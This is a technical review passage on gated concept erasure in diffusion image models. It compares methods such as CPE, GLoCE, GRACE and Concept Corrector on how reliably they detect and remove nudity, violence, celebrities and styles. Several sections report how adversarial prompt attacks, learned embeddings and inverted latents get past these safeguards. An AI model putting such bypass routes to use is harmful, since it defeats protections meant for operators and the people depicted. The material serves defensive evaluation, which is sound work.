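The masks only partly exclude the background, because each one is a sigmoid of the attention value A. For nudity, the keyword mask is 1/(1 + e^(−10(A − 0.1))), which equals 0.27 where there is no attention. Once the trigger is active, the background therefore still gets more than a quarter of the full weight.

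Kil and colleagues tested EBSG on four sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judged the images. The first four columns give the percentage of images that still showed a person and were at most partly unsafe. The FID compares images for ordinary captions before and after the edit.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | COCO FID |
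|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.1 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | – |
| ESD (always-on) | 85.9 | 78.5 | 71.1 | 64.9 | 4.91 |
| SLD, medium | 78.9 | 35.4 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 12.26 |
| SLD, maximum | 87.3 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 | 18.46 |
| EBSG | 97.2 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 97.4 | 6.31 |

EBSG was by far the most effective of these methods, and it changed ordinary images much less than SLD did. But ESD, which has no gate, changed them even less, so EBSG's trigger must have activated for some ordinary captions. Kil and colleagues tuned the threshold and strength for each concept, which may have given EBSG an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

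A further test supports the argument about coarse corrections, though not for every concept. Across seven categories of I2P prompts, 73.6% of images were acceptable with separate families and 67.6% with a single average per concept. Using separate families raised the rate by about 12 percentage points for self-harm and 10 for illegal activity, but did not raise it for sexual content. These results are somewhat uncertain because the judge's ratings matched human ratings on 93% of sexual images but only 70% of harassment images.

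In *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) independently reach a similar conclusion about broad concepts. In their examples, earlier methods remove blood from violent images but leave gunfights and riots. They generate pairs of images with and without the concept, cluster the differences between their CLIP embeddings, and turn each cluster into a text embedding that serves as a negative prompt. Their gate uses only the user's prompt. It selects the most similar cluster, or none if the similarity is below a threshold. On I2P, the share of images flagged by the Q16 classifier fell from 35.6% to 5.2%. As with Gaussian Core LoRA, comparing the prompt with several descriptions helps a prompt-based gate handle a broad concept.

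### Concept Corrector: checking a preview

The most direct way to find a concept in an image is to look at the image. Halfway through generation the latent is still too noisy for that, but the U-Net's noise estimate makes it possible to calculate a preview. At step t, the latent is a mixture of the finished image and noise, z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t ε, with known weights a_t and b_t. Putting in the estimated noise ε̂ and solving for z_0 gives:

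ẑ_0 = (z_t − b_t ε̂) / a_t

The autoencoder can decode this predicted latent into an ordinary picture. Early previews lack detail, but they are much easier to recognise than the noisy latent.

*Concept Corrector* uses such previews after 10 and 30 of the 50 denoising steps. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters receives the preview and a list of concepts and answers yes or no for each. This is a hard gate with one value per image. If every answer is no, generation continues unchanged. If the answer for a target is yes, the method alters the cross-attention layers for the remaining steps:

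output = (1 − M)·Attn(z, c) + M·Attn′(z, s)

Here s is the surrogate concept, for example "Covered from neck to toe in clothing" for nudity, and Attn′ is a slightly softened version of the usual attention. If the first check found the target, the mask M covers only the positions that respond most strongly to the target's name. If the second check found it, M covers the whole image, because few steps remain and the correction has to be stronger.

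Both choices made a measurable difference when the concept to erase was nudity. When the first mask also covered the whole picture, erasure worked about as well, but the CLIP score between image and prompt fell from 26.5 to 20.9. The local mask therefore preserves the rest of what the user asked for. When the second mask was local too, the share of images with nudity rose from 4% to 10%.

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the target, and the CLIP score for COCO captions that mention none of the targets:

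| Method | Nudity | Shocking content | Bird | Couch | Van Gogh | Monet | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 31.73 |
| MACE | 5.0 | 48.5 | 3.5 | 15.0 | 59.0 | 36.5 | 31.23 |
| SLD, maximum | 3.5 | 42.0 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 28.91 |
| *Concept Corrector* | 4.0 | 37.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 30.81 |

Unlike the other methods, this one works about equally well for objects, styles and nudity. Shocking content remains difficult, probably because it has no typical appearance. Adversarial prompts had little effect, as expected, since the gate doesn't take the prompt as input. Birds appeared in 1% of images from these prompts, compared with 30% for MACE.

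The lower CLIP score on ordinary captions shows that the gate opened for some of them. Some of these triggers may be correct. For example, a caption about a living room may not mention a couch, but the picture will probably contain one, and the gate should open if it does.

### Too early to detect, too late to correct

A gate that reads the unfinished image has hardly anything to detect at the start, but by the time the target is easy to recognise, the layout is fixed and few steps remain to change it. The *Concept Corrector* experiments measured both effects for nudity by varying when the checks ran. Without any check, 61.5% of images contained nudity.

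| Steps completed before the check | Nudity with this check alone (%) | Nudity with an additional check after 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 13.5 | – |
| 20 | 22.5 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 52.5 | 5.5 |

A check before the first step is almost useless because the preview shows almost nothing. Detection improves quickly after that and is nearly perfect from the midpoint onwards. However, when the only check comes after 40 steps, more than half of the images still contain nudity. The detector nearly always finds the nudity at that point, so it is the correction that fails.

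A single check works best after only 10 steps, when detection is still imperfect, evidently because missing some targets does less harm than finding all of them too late. A second check catches much of what the first one misses. On its own, a check after 30 steps removes nudity from about a third of the affected images, but after an earlier check it removes nudity from about 70% of the images that still contain it. The earlier check has probably partly corrected some of these images, so they need less further change.

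The type of correction also matters. When a negative prompt replaced the attention-based correction in the same experiments, with the two checks still in place, nudity remained in 48.5% of images, compared with 18.5% when the negative prompt acted from the first step. A negative prompt can keep a body from appearing but does little to remove one already there, so a gate that opens late needs a correction strong enough to overwrite existing content.

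Starting the correction very early can change the whole composition, so Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 warm-up steps, and never more than half of the total. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of early guidance, but they limit its area and strength instead of delaying it. EBSG tests the image at every step and applies guidance only once the test triggers it. When Kil and colleagues removed this trigger, so that guidance acted from the first step on every image, the additional steering made erasure worse, reducing the share of acceptable I2P images from 73.6% to 63.8%.

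The best step for detection depends on the concept. Bodies and birds are recognisable in early previews, while Van Gogh's brushwork appears later. Removing a style also depends more on the second check and its correction of the whole picture. When that correction was only local, the share of images that still showed Monet's style rose from 3.5% to 16.5%, while the share that still showed birds rose only from 3.5% to 6.5%. GRACE addresses the differences in timing by using a separate starting step for each concept, but someone has to choose each step in advance.

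Detection seems to depend on how far the image has developed, not on how many steps the model has taken. When the checks ran after 20% and 60% of the process, nudity remained in 2.5 to 4% of images whether the sampler used 10 steps or 1,000.

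## How reliable is the detection, and what does each kind of error do?

A missed detection is usually worse than a false trigger. If the gate stays closed for a target prompt, the original model runs uncorrected and can produce the target. If the gate opens for a harmless prompt, that prompt gets the same correction an always-on adapter would have applied. Adding a gate to a module therefore usually spares harmless requests the correction but lets the target through more often. The size of each effect depends on the gate's error rates and on how rare the target is.

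### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 ask for the target. The gate opens for 98% of these and, by mistake, for 1% of the rest. The model produces the target for 2% of target prompts when the correction is active and for 95% when it is not. These rates are invented for illustration.

The gate opens for 980 of the 1,000 target prompts and misses 20. It also opens for 9,990 harmless prompts, which is 1% of 999,000. Only 980 of the 10,970 openings, about 9%, are correct. Both error rates are low, but harmless prompts are so common that they account for most of the openings.

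| | Always-on | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Target prompts that still produce the target | 20 | about 39 |
| Harmless prompts that receive the correction | 999,000 | 9,990 |

The gate missed 20 prompts, and 19 of them (95%) leaked. The correction failed on about 20 of the other 980 (2%), which brings the total to 39 leaks. The gate nearly doubles the number of leaks, but it avoids applying the correction to 99% of the harmless prompts.

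In general, let m be the rate of missed detections, f the failure rate of the correction, and b the rate at which the unedited model produces the target. Then:

leak rate = m·b + (1 − m)·f

The gate adds m(b − f) to the always-on leak rate f, where m is the share of target prompts the gate misses and b is the leak rate without correction. The more thorough the correction, the more sensitive the gate has to be. To reduce leaks from 39 to 22 in this example, the gate could miss only about 0.2% of target prompts.

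The formula assumes that the gate and the correction fail independently. If both fail on the same unusual wordings, the gate adds few leaks, because the correction wouldn't have worked on those prompts anyway. If the gate misses only such prompts, the total stays at about 20.

The average rate of false triggers can also be misleading. Suppose the target is a celebrity and 20,000 of the harmless prompts name other celebrities. If nearly all the false triggers fall on this group, half of these prompts get the correction, and their outputs are the ones it is most likely to damage.

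False positives add up as targets are added. If 50 independent gates each open for 1% of harmless prompts, about 40% of harmless prompts would open at least one. Real gates for similar targets probably open for many of the same prompts, so the actual share should be lower.

### Few papers measure the detector itself

Using real numbers in this example would require error rates for the gate alone, which are rarely reported. The *Concept Corrector* experiments measure how well the vision-language model detects nudity in previews at different steps. Tian and colleagues show a histogram of the errors that their gate compares with its threshold. The radius in Gaussian Core LoRA covers a chosen share of the training prompts, but this doesn't give a detection rate for new prompts.

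The main results for CPE, GLoCE, GRACE and the prototype method of Cai and colleagues are measured only on finished images, so they do not separate the gate's behaviour from the correction's effect. The target may appear in an image because the gate stayed closed or because the correction was too weak. A neighbouring concept may survive because the gate stayed closed or because the correction was harmless.

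Gong and colleagues report that GRACE has a 17.86% higher reduction rate for unsafe content than the average of five other methods, and a 52.14% lower FID for concepts that should be preserved. These figures measure the combined effect of the gate, the adapter and its training. GRACE's threshold uses the same fixed margin for every layer and concept, instead of one fitted to measured errors.

An experiment with GLoCE helps to separate the two causes. Lee and colleagues varied η, which scales the correction for nudity but plays no part in the gate. They counted exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts, for which the unedited model scores 743. They also measured how often UnlearnDiff, an automated search for adversarial prompts, brought nudity back:

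| η | Exposed body parts on I2P | UnlearnDiff success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 77 | 59.15 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 51.41 |
| 2.5 | 32 | 38.03 |
| 5.0 | 8 | 39.44 |

On I2P, a stronger correction removed most of the remaining nudity, so in most of these cases the gate must have been at least partly open and the original correction too weak. The attack success rate stopped falling at η = 2.5. Many of the remaining failures may be missed detections, which increasing η can't fix.

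### Near neighbours

False triggers are most likely for concepts that resemble the target, as the neighbour gap shows. Lee and colleagues tested how GLoCE's settings affect this problem, using 600 of their two-person prompts with 50 celebrities erased. One percentage point therefore corresponds to six images.

GLoCE subtracts the average features of a general concept, and the choice of this reference point affects how well it preserves the other person. With "a celebrity", the detector still recognised the other person in 95.17% of images. The rate fell to 93.83% with "a person", 91.33% with "an object" and 87.83% with an empty prompt. Recognition of the erased celebrity stayed between 0.67% and 1.17%, so using "a celebrity" protected the other person with almost no loss of erasure.

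The anchor concepts have a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues replaced the usual three similar anchors with dissimilar ones, recognition of the other person fell to 90.50%. Replacing the usual three with all 100 celebrities from the test raised it only to 96.00%. At least for celebrities, a few similar anchors therefore work almost as well as using everyone in the test.

Other settings reduce one error at the expense of the other. The standard gate measures each feature along a single direction. Adding directions makes the gate miss more targets:

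| Directions used by the gate | Erased celebrity recognised (%) | Other celebrity recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 95.17 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 95.50 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 97.33 |
| 8 | 13.00 | 98.67 |
| 16 | 14.83 | 98.83 |

A more detailed description of the target makes the gate open less often, even for the target, because the extra directions also raise the scores of the anchors, and the threshold rises with them.

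Making the gate switch more gradually worsened both erasure and preservation. In one such setting, recognition of the erased celebrity rose to 4.67% and recognition of the other person fell to 88.67%. A gradual gate can apply some of the correction to neighbours just below the threshold and too little of it to targets just above.

GLoCE erased everyday objects less reliably than celebrities. For prompts that combine an airplane with another object, a classifier still recognised the airplane in 8.47% of images with GLoCE, 15.25% with ESD and 21.18% with MACE. For dogs, the figures were 5.08%, 14.41% and 7.63%. GLoCE's remaining failures could be missed detections or weak corrections.

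### Prompts that only hint at the target

A gate that depends on the prompt seems likely to miss requests that never name the target. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few independent tests of CPE, using 142 I2P prompts for which the unedited model nearly always produces nudity. The paper also presents S-GRACE, an always-on method unrelated to GRACE.

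CPE still produced nudity for five of these 142 prompts (3.52%). The rates for always-on methods ranged from 2.11% for S-GRACE to 26.76% for Receler. CPE's gate must therefore have opened for nearly all the prompts, even though Lee and colleagues built it from only the keywords "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". The prompts presumably contain other wording with related embeddings. The result is weaker evidence about images where nudity appears by chance, with no hint in the prompt.

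### Broad concepts with many forms

For broad concepts such as violence, Cai and colleagues use up to 16 descriptions per concept, called prototypes. They compared their method with AdaVD, a gated method that uses no prototypes, and with two always-on methods, ESD and TRCE. The table gives the percentage of I2P images that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate:

| Category | Unedited | ESD | TRCE | AdaVD (gated) | Prototypes (gated) |
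|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 16.7 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content | 54.5 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Shocking content | 42.1 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 17.5 | 10.1 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 5.8 |

The prototype method did better than AdaVD in every category, although the two also differ in how they correct the image. It roughly matched TRCE, so an always-on method can handle broad concepts about as well. In this test, Cai and colleagues pooled the prototypes for all seven categories because a prompt may involve several kinds of harm. But the method selects only one prototype per prompt, which may leave a second kind of harm uncorrected.

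The number of prototypes affects both erasure and image quality. Cai and colleagues tested between 1 and 128 prototypes for sexual and shocking content. Increasing the number from 1 to 16 improved erasure but made the images match their prompts less closely. Above 16, erasure remained strong and the images regained much of their match to the prompts. They chose 16 as a compromise.

More prototypes also create more opportunities for false triggers. To interpret the prototypes, Cai and colleagues looked up the words with the most similar embeddings. Five of the 16 prototypes for illegal activity described graffiti, murals or street art, probably because web captions often associate graffiti with vandalism. Some of the violence prototypes were close to "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "bartender", and some for harassment were close to "smiles" and "laughter". A request for a legal mural or a football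 match could therefore trigger the correction, depending on the threshold. They don't report how often this happens.

Their other results are consistent with more false triggers for broad concepts than for narrow ones. In the adversarial tests described below, the prototype method did worse than ESD on preservation, with an FID of 45.1 compared with 33.3 (lower is better). When erasing three artists' styles instead, the method changed other concepts less than any competitor did, with an LPIPS of 0.18 compared with 0.33 for the next best.

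A better detector would solve only part of the problem, because always-on methods, which have no gate that could miss a prompt, also produce unsafe images for broad concepts. Yin and colleagues' S-GRACE did so for 6.93% of ordinary prompts about violence and 12.24% of those about illegal activity. Under the UnlearnDiff attack, these rates rose to 37.62% and 73.47%, while the rate for nudity was 12.68%.

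### Adversarial prompts and adversarial training

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinearity of CPE's gate "may hinder broad-area erasure" when training includes only a few examples of the target. The gate can learn to open for those examples but stay closed for a slightly different description, like the gate that missed the paraphrase in the two-dimensional example.

Their answer is adversarial training. After an initial round of ordinary training, they alternate between two stages. In one, they freeze the module and search for altered versions of the target's embedding that get past it. In the other, they retrain the module to erase those versions as well, by minimising:

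L_erase(target) + (1/N) Σ L_erase(altered version n) + λ·L_anchor

The sum runs over N altered versions. The middle term widens the region where the module works, and the last term is the attention anchoring loss, weighted by λ. The method needed 16 altered versions and five rounds of training for celebrities, and 64 versions and 20 rounds for nudity.

This training helped the module cover more of its target, even with ordinary prompts. The detector still recognised 2.23% of the 50 erased celebrities without the training, but only 0.37% with it. It recognised other celebrities at nearly the same rate, 88.31% without the training and 88.26% with it.

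Yin and colleagues compared CPE with always-on methods on the 142 nudity prompts and on adversarial versions from three attacks. All the methods in the table except ESD use adversarial training. The first four columns give the percentage of prompts that produced nudity, and the CLIP score is for ordinary COCO captions:

| Method | Ordinary prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | COCO CLIP score |
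|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.25 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 31.34 |
| ESD | 14.00 | 75.00 | 26.06 | 80.00 | 30.12 |
| RECE | 15.49 | 64.79 | 13.38 | 65.49 | 30.95 |
| Receler | 26.76 | 31.20 | 1.10 | 42.25 | 31.02 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.75 | 19.72 | 16.90 | 21.13 | 29.30 |
| STEREO | 3.52 | 29.58 | 7.75 | 30.99 | 30.23 |
| S-GRACE | 2.11 | 14.79 | 5.63 | 12.68 | 29.44 |
| CPE (gated) | 3.52 | 37.32 | 0.00 | 30.28 | 31.19 |

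CPE is far more robust than ESD and about as robust as STEREO. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE resist P4D and UnlearnDiff better, but their images match ordinary captions less well, as measured by CLIP score. This matters because a model that can no longer produce coherent images is trivially robust. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of S-GRACE's training that protects other concepts, UnlearnDiff never succeeded, but the CLIP score fell to 16.70.

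Results sometimes differ between papers. Ring-A-Bell succeeded against ESD in 26.06% of cases here but in 61.70% in the CPE paper. Lee and colleagues also report that UnlearnDiff never recovered Van Gogh's style from CPE, while Yin and colleagues found that it succeeded on six of 50 prompts (12%). Receler, STEREO and S-GRACE all scored 0% in that test. The two teams may have used different classifiers or attack settings.

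The CPE paper gives results for six of the 50 erased celebrities. Ring-A-Bell succeeded in 1.14% of cases against CPE, compared with 30.48% for ESD and 29.33% for MACE. UCE scored 0%, but it had also lost most of the celebrities it should have kept.

GLoCE has no adversarial training and is less robust than CPE to the UnlearnDiff attack, which succeeded 39.44% of the time against GLoCE's standard setting. The attack succeeded more often against MACE, at 66.90% in Lee and colleagues' CPE experiments. Another attack, PEZ, never succeeded against GLoCE, but it succeeded 1.41% of the time against MACE, 4.23% against RECE and 12.68% against UCE.

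The prototype method, like the sparse autoencoder gate, did well in its developers' own tests. Cai and colleagues measured attack success rates of 6.7% for Ring-A-Bell, 14.5% for P4D and 13.3% for UnlearnDiff. In the same tests, TRCE had the same rate for Ring-A-Bell (6.7%) and lower rates for P4D (2.0%) and UnlearnDiff (7.7%).

Together, these results show neither that a gate makes erasure fragile nor that it adds robustness. Adversarial training seems to matter more than whether the module has a gate.

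### Inputs other than text

Users can also give an image model inputs other than ordinary text. Personalisation tools learn an embedding from example pictures and use it like a new word in the prompt. Editing tools convert an existing picture into an inverted latent, the starting noise from which the model can recreate the picture. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well erasure works with these inputs.

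Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. They then used an object detector to measure how often the target appeared in the outputs. The embeddings and latents came from either the original model or the erased model, and using the erased model requires access to its weights. The last row adds IRECE, a repair they propose.

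| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent, original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
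| The same, with IRECE | 35.1 | 54.4 | 42.2 |

Receler's adversarial training protected it against adversarial prompts and embeddings from the original model, but not against inverted latents. Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly break the connection between words and images, and leave the model able to generate the target. The weakness to inverted latents may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because the user must already have a picture of the target. It matters most for services that let people edit uploaded photos.

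In the ordinary text test, cars still appeared in 44 to 59% of images, depending on the method, while birds appeared in 3 to 10%. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to erase because they vary so much in appearance.

None of the three methods has a gate, so these experiments don't directly measure missed detections. But when the prompt is empty and the target is in the starting noise, a gate that depends only on the prompt would have nothing to detect, while a gate that uses image features might detect the target. Some evidence for this comes from CCE, an attack that uses learned embeddings. In Lee and colleagues' nudity tests, CCE succeeded against GLoCE 30.99% of the time, compared with 47.89% for RECE, 58.45% for UCE and 68.31% for MACE.

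IRECE adds image-based detection to a model from which a concept has already been erased. About a fifth of the way through denoising, it uses the target's name to compute cross-attention maps and adds them up across layers. Positions where the total reaches a threshold form a mask M, and IRECE replaces the latent z at these positions with fresh noise ξ:

z_new = (1 − M)·z + M·ξ

The erased model then continues denoising and fills the gap with other content. The method applies a hard gate to each image position at a single step, close to the point where a single check worked best in the *Concept Corrector* experiments.

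IRECE reduced the target's appearance by 40 to 58 percentage points in the hardest test, but the target still appeared in 35 to 54% of images. Weng and colleagues don't report how accurate the masks were, so it is unclear whether IRECE missed the object in those images or the model drew it again from the surrounding context. They also tested only on images meant to contain the target, so their results don't measure how often IRECE would add noise to a harmless picture.

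## How much of the benefit comes from the gate itself?

The direct way to measure a gate's benefit is to run the same method with and without it. Lyu and colleagues did this for SPM, Lee and colleagues for CPE, and Gong and colleagues for GRACE. In all three tests, concepts not targeted for erasure changed less with the gate. The gate weakened erasure in SPM and strengthened it in CPE, while GRACE's test could not measure the gate's effect on erasure.

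### Why comparisons between methods do not isolate the gate

Most published results compare a gated method with older always-on methods that also differ in training loss, edited layers, rank and protected concepts. A bound in the appendix of Gaussian Core LoRA helps to explain the problem. For a gated LoRA adapter with gate value g and layer input x:

‖change in output‖ ≤ g · ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ · ‖x‖

(Gaussian Core LoRA's variable core can raise this limit by up to half.) The output for a harmless prompt may therefore change little either because the gate is nearly closed or because training kept A and B small, and a good specificity score doesn't show which.

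Training choices can matter more than the gate. CPE's training adds noise to the concepts it protects. When Lee and colleagues made this noise ten times stronger, recognition of the 50 erased celebrities rose from 0.37% to 23.56%. When they protected only COCO captions instead of similar celebrities and related phrases, recognition of other celebrities fell from 88.26% to 81.56%, compared with 83.96% when they removed the gate.

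The choice of layers matters too. When GRACE's adapters were only in the U-Net's early blocks, 41.8% of images still contained nudity, compared with none when the adapters were in the middle and late blocks. Rank seems less important, at least for SPM, since Lyu and colleagues found no consistent difference among adapters of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8 when erasing Mickey Mouse.

MapRoute shows that a module can be selective without a working gate. Its single-object results came from one Mapper, which is effectively always on, so they reflect the Mapper's training, not the routing.

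### The same method with and without its gate

The table summarises the three direct tests. For SPM, both columns include the anchoring loss.

| Test | Measure | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, Mickey erased | CLIP error rate, Mickey (%, higher is better) | 35.12 | 13.50 |
| | FID, Snoopy | 50.33 | 31.28 |
| | FID, legislator | 27.29 | 10.67 |
| CPE, 50 celebrities erased | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | 9.83 | 0.37 |
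| | Other celebrities recognised (%) | 83.96 | 88.26 |
| | Artistic styles, KID × 100 | 1.83 | 0.01 |
| GRACE, nudity erased | Images with nudity (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | COCO CLIP score | 22.15 | 25.38 |
| | COCO FID | 27.50 | 19.27 |

Lyu and colleagues also tested SPM without its anchoring loss. When they removed the gate as well, the CLIP error rate for Mickey was 78.88% and the FID for Snoopy was 103.50. Adding only the gate reduced these to 41.12% and 42.25, about as much as adding only the anchoring loss. The two protections therefore overlap, but using both preserved other concepts better than using either alone. The FID for COCO captions, a common measure, stayed between 13.12 and 13.66 in all four versions, so it would have shown almost none of the difference.

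SPM's CLIP error rate fell by more than half with the gate, which is hard to explain. The test prompts contain the word "Mickey", so according to SPM's formula the gate value should be 1 and the gate should not change the erasure. Lyu and colleagues argue that such scores mostly reflect the background. That may explain why a weaker correction is enough, but not why the gate weakened it. The versions with and without the gate may have differed in some other way, so the size of the gate's effect is uncertain.

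Lee and colleagues replaced CPE's gated module with a plain low-rank adapter and kept the anchoring loss and adversarial training. The plain version did worse than MACE on all three measures in the table, so CPE's lead over MACE depends on the gated module.

Removing the anchoring loss but keeping the gate reduced recognition of other celebrities to 72.54%, a bigger drop than removing the gate caused. The KID for artistic styles, however, rose only to 0.12. The anchoring loss mainly protects concepts like those in the training data, which here were celebrities, while the gate does more for concepts that the developers didn't think to protect.

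However, this test changes more than the gate value. The plain adapter also lacks the attention step that lets CPE process each token in context, and it has fewer trainable parameters. The full method uses gate values to select which of the 50 modules corrects each token, so removing them also required a different rule for combining modules. The test kept the settings chosen for the full method, which may have put the plain adapter at a disadvantage.

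In the GRACE test, the unedited model's CLIP score on COCO captions was 26.73. The score fell by 4.58 points without the gate and by 1.35 with it, so the gate prevented about 70% of the loss. The training penalty on changes outside the sensitive subspace mattered slightly more, since removing it lowered the score by 5.43 points, to 21.30. Gong and colleagues use the term "energy-driven dynamic gating" for both the gate and the factor that controls its timing, so they may have switched off both in the version without the gate. All versions removed nudity completely, so the test can't show whether the gate weakened the erasure.

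The evidence for the other methods is less direct:

- **GLoCE:** The supplement has no test with the gate off. The closest comparison is with LEACE, the ungated method on which GLoCE builds. After Lee and colleagues erased Anne Hathaway, the detector still recognised her in 17.33% of images with LEACE and 2.00% with GLoCE, and the other person in 30.67% and 96.67%. But GLoCE also replaces the target's features with those of a surrogate, so the gate isn't the only difference.
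- **Gaussian Core LoRA:** Gong and colleagues compare it with ordinary LoRA but don't switch off the gate alone. For sexual content, 4.8% of images were unsafe with ordinary LoRA and none with the full method. They don't report specificity for this comparison.
- **MapRoute:** The ablation table in the main paper varies the loss terms and the number of layers, but not the router.

### Does a gate weaken erasure?

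SPM and CPE may have opposite results because they add the gate at different stages. SPM trains its adapter first and applies the gate during generation, when a gate value below 1 can only weaken the correction. CPE trains the gate and the correction together, so the correction can become stronger while the gate protects other concepts.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows how this works. The neighbour's overlap with the target is 0.8, so an edit of strength a moves the target by a and the neighbour by 0.8a. Suppose that training tries to move the target by 1 and the neighbour by 0:

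loss = (1 − a)² + λ(0.8a)²

The loss weights the neighbour by λ and is lowest at a = 1/(1 + 0.64λ). With λ = 1, a is 0.61, so the target receives only 61% of the intended correction. A gate value of 0.007 for the neighbour makes the second term negligible and raises a to almost 1.

The leak-rate formula in the previous section assumes that the correction fails equally often with and without a gate. Joint training can lower that failure rate, and in CPE this improvement seems to have outweighed any missed detections. Consistent with this, removing CPE's anchoring loss also made the erasure more thorough, with only 0.07% of the erased celebrities still recognised.

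A developer can also compensate for a gate added later by training a stronger adapter. When Lyu and colleagues raised SPM's strength setting η from 1 to 10 for Snoopy, the CLIP error rate rose from 20.12% to 41.38%, while the FID rose only from 28.39 to 29.80 for Mickey and from 7.40 to 10.08 for legislators. When the target was Mickey, the version with anchoring but no gate had a lower error rate of 35.12% and changed the other cartoon characters more, with FIDs between 43 and 57. The targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a gated adapter can erase as much with less damage to other concepts.

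### Does the gate matter more with many modules?

Lyu and colleagues introduced SPM's gate for models with several modules installed, where unwanted corrections could add up. Suppose each of N ungated modules adds a correction of size e on an unrelated prompt. The squared size of their sum is about Ne² if the corrections point in unrelated directions, and N²e² if they all point the same way. A gate value of g for every module multiplies either result by g². The gate therefore prevents more damage as N grows, but the proportion it prevents stays the same.

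The three direct tests can't confirm this because none of them varies the number of modules. The SPM and GRACE tests each cover one concept, and the CPE test covers 50.

The comparison of methods in the GRACE paper gives only indirect evidence. As the number of erased cartoon characters rose from one to three, the CLIP score on COCO captions changed as follows:

| Method | One erased | Three erased | Change |
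|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 25.93 | 24.09 | −1.84 |
| MACE | 25.13 | 23.44 | −1.69 |
| SPEED | 26.31 | 24.53 | −1.78 |
| SPM (gated) | 26.19 | 24.07 | −2.12 |
| GRACE (gated) | 26.65 | 26.06 | −0.59 |

The score fell least with GRACE and most with SPM, whose gate has no threshold, so a gate doesn't necessarily stop damage from accumulating.

### Comparisons by other teams

Tests by teams that developed neither of the methods being compared don't consistently favour gates. Li and colleagues, who developed MapRoute, tested the always-on MACE against SPM and GLoCE. They erased one celebrity at a time and measured how often a detector recognised the target and 100 other celebrities:

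| Method | Adam Driver (%) | Others (%) | Adriana Lima (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.20 | 91.12 | 83.60 | 91.12 |
| MACE | 0.80 | 88.56 | 0.00 | 89.20 |
| SPM (gated) | 2.80 | 81.36 | 3.20 | 80.95 |
| GLoCE (gated) | 0.00 | 79.40 | 81.60 | 91.16 |

MACE did better overall than either gated method. GLoCE barely changed anything when the target was Adriana Lima, as if its gate had stayed closed. It erased Adam Driver completely but also lost about 12 percentage points on the others, as if the gate had opened too easily.

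Li and colleagues also report results for 50 erased celebrities, but their MACE figures for this test are identical to those from the two-person test in the GLoCE paper. The figures may come from the two-person test, so they are a poor basis for comparing MACE with GLoCE.

The Gaussian Core LoRA experiments include AdaVD, the gated method on which CARE builds. AdaVD produced unsafe images 9.9% of the time, averaged over seven categories of unsafe content, compared with 10.9% for ESD-x. It changed ordinary images more than ESD-x did, with a COCO FID of 43.8 compared with 36.8. The gated prototype method of Cai and colleagues changed ordinary images less than either AdaVD or ESD-x.

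In the GRACE experiments, SPM erased Snoopy better than ESD did, with a CLIP score of 19.38 compared with 25.44 (lower is better). SPM also changed Winnie the Pooh and Hello Kitty less than ESD did, but it changed Pikachu more.

Each of the three teams was presenting a rival method and had little reason to tune the older ones carefully. But SPM also did worst on specificity in the independent tests by Saha and colleagues.

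### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use the same adapter and training data throughout and change only the gate. An identity from the Gaussian Core LoRA appendix separates the two errors to measure:

gC − YC* = g(C − C*) + (g − Y)C*

Y is 1 if the target is present and 0 if it is absent. C is the learned correction and C* is the ideal one. The first term on the right is the error in the correction, and the second is the error in detection. A gate that uses the true labels sets g equal to Y, so only the correction error remains.

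The test would compare four gate settings with the same prompts and starting noise:

| Gate | Target prompts show | Neighbouring and unrelated prompts show |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | Failures of the correction | Side effects without a gate |
| True labels | Failures of the correction | No change |
| Learned | The added effect of missed detections | Side effects that the gate lets through |
| Constant below 1 | The effect of a weaker correction | Side effects of a weaker correction |

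Comparing the learned gate with a constant gate shows whether the learned gate helps by detecting the target or only by weakening the adapter. If the two perform equally well, detection adds no benefit.

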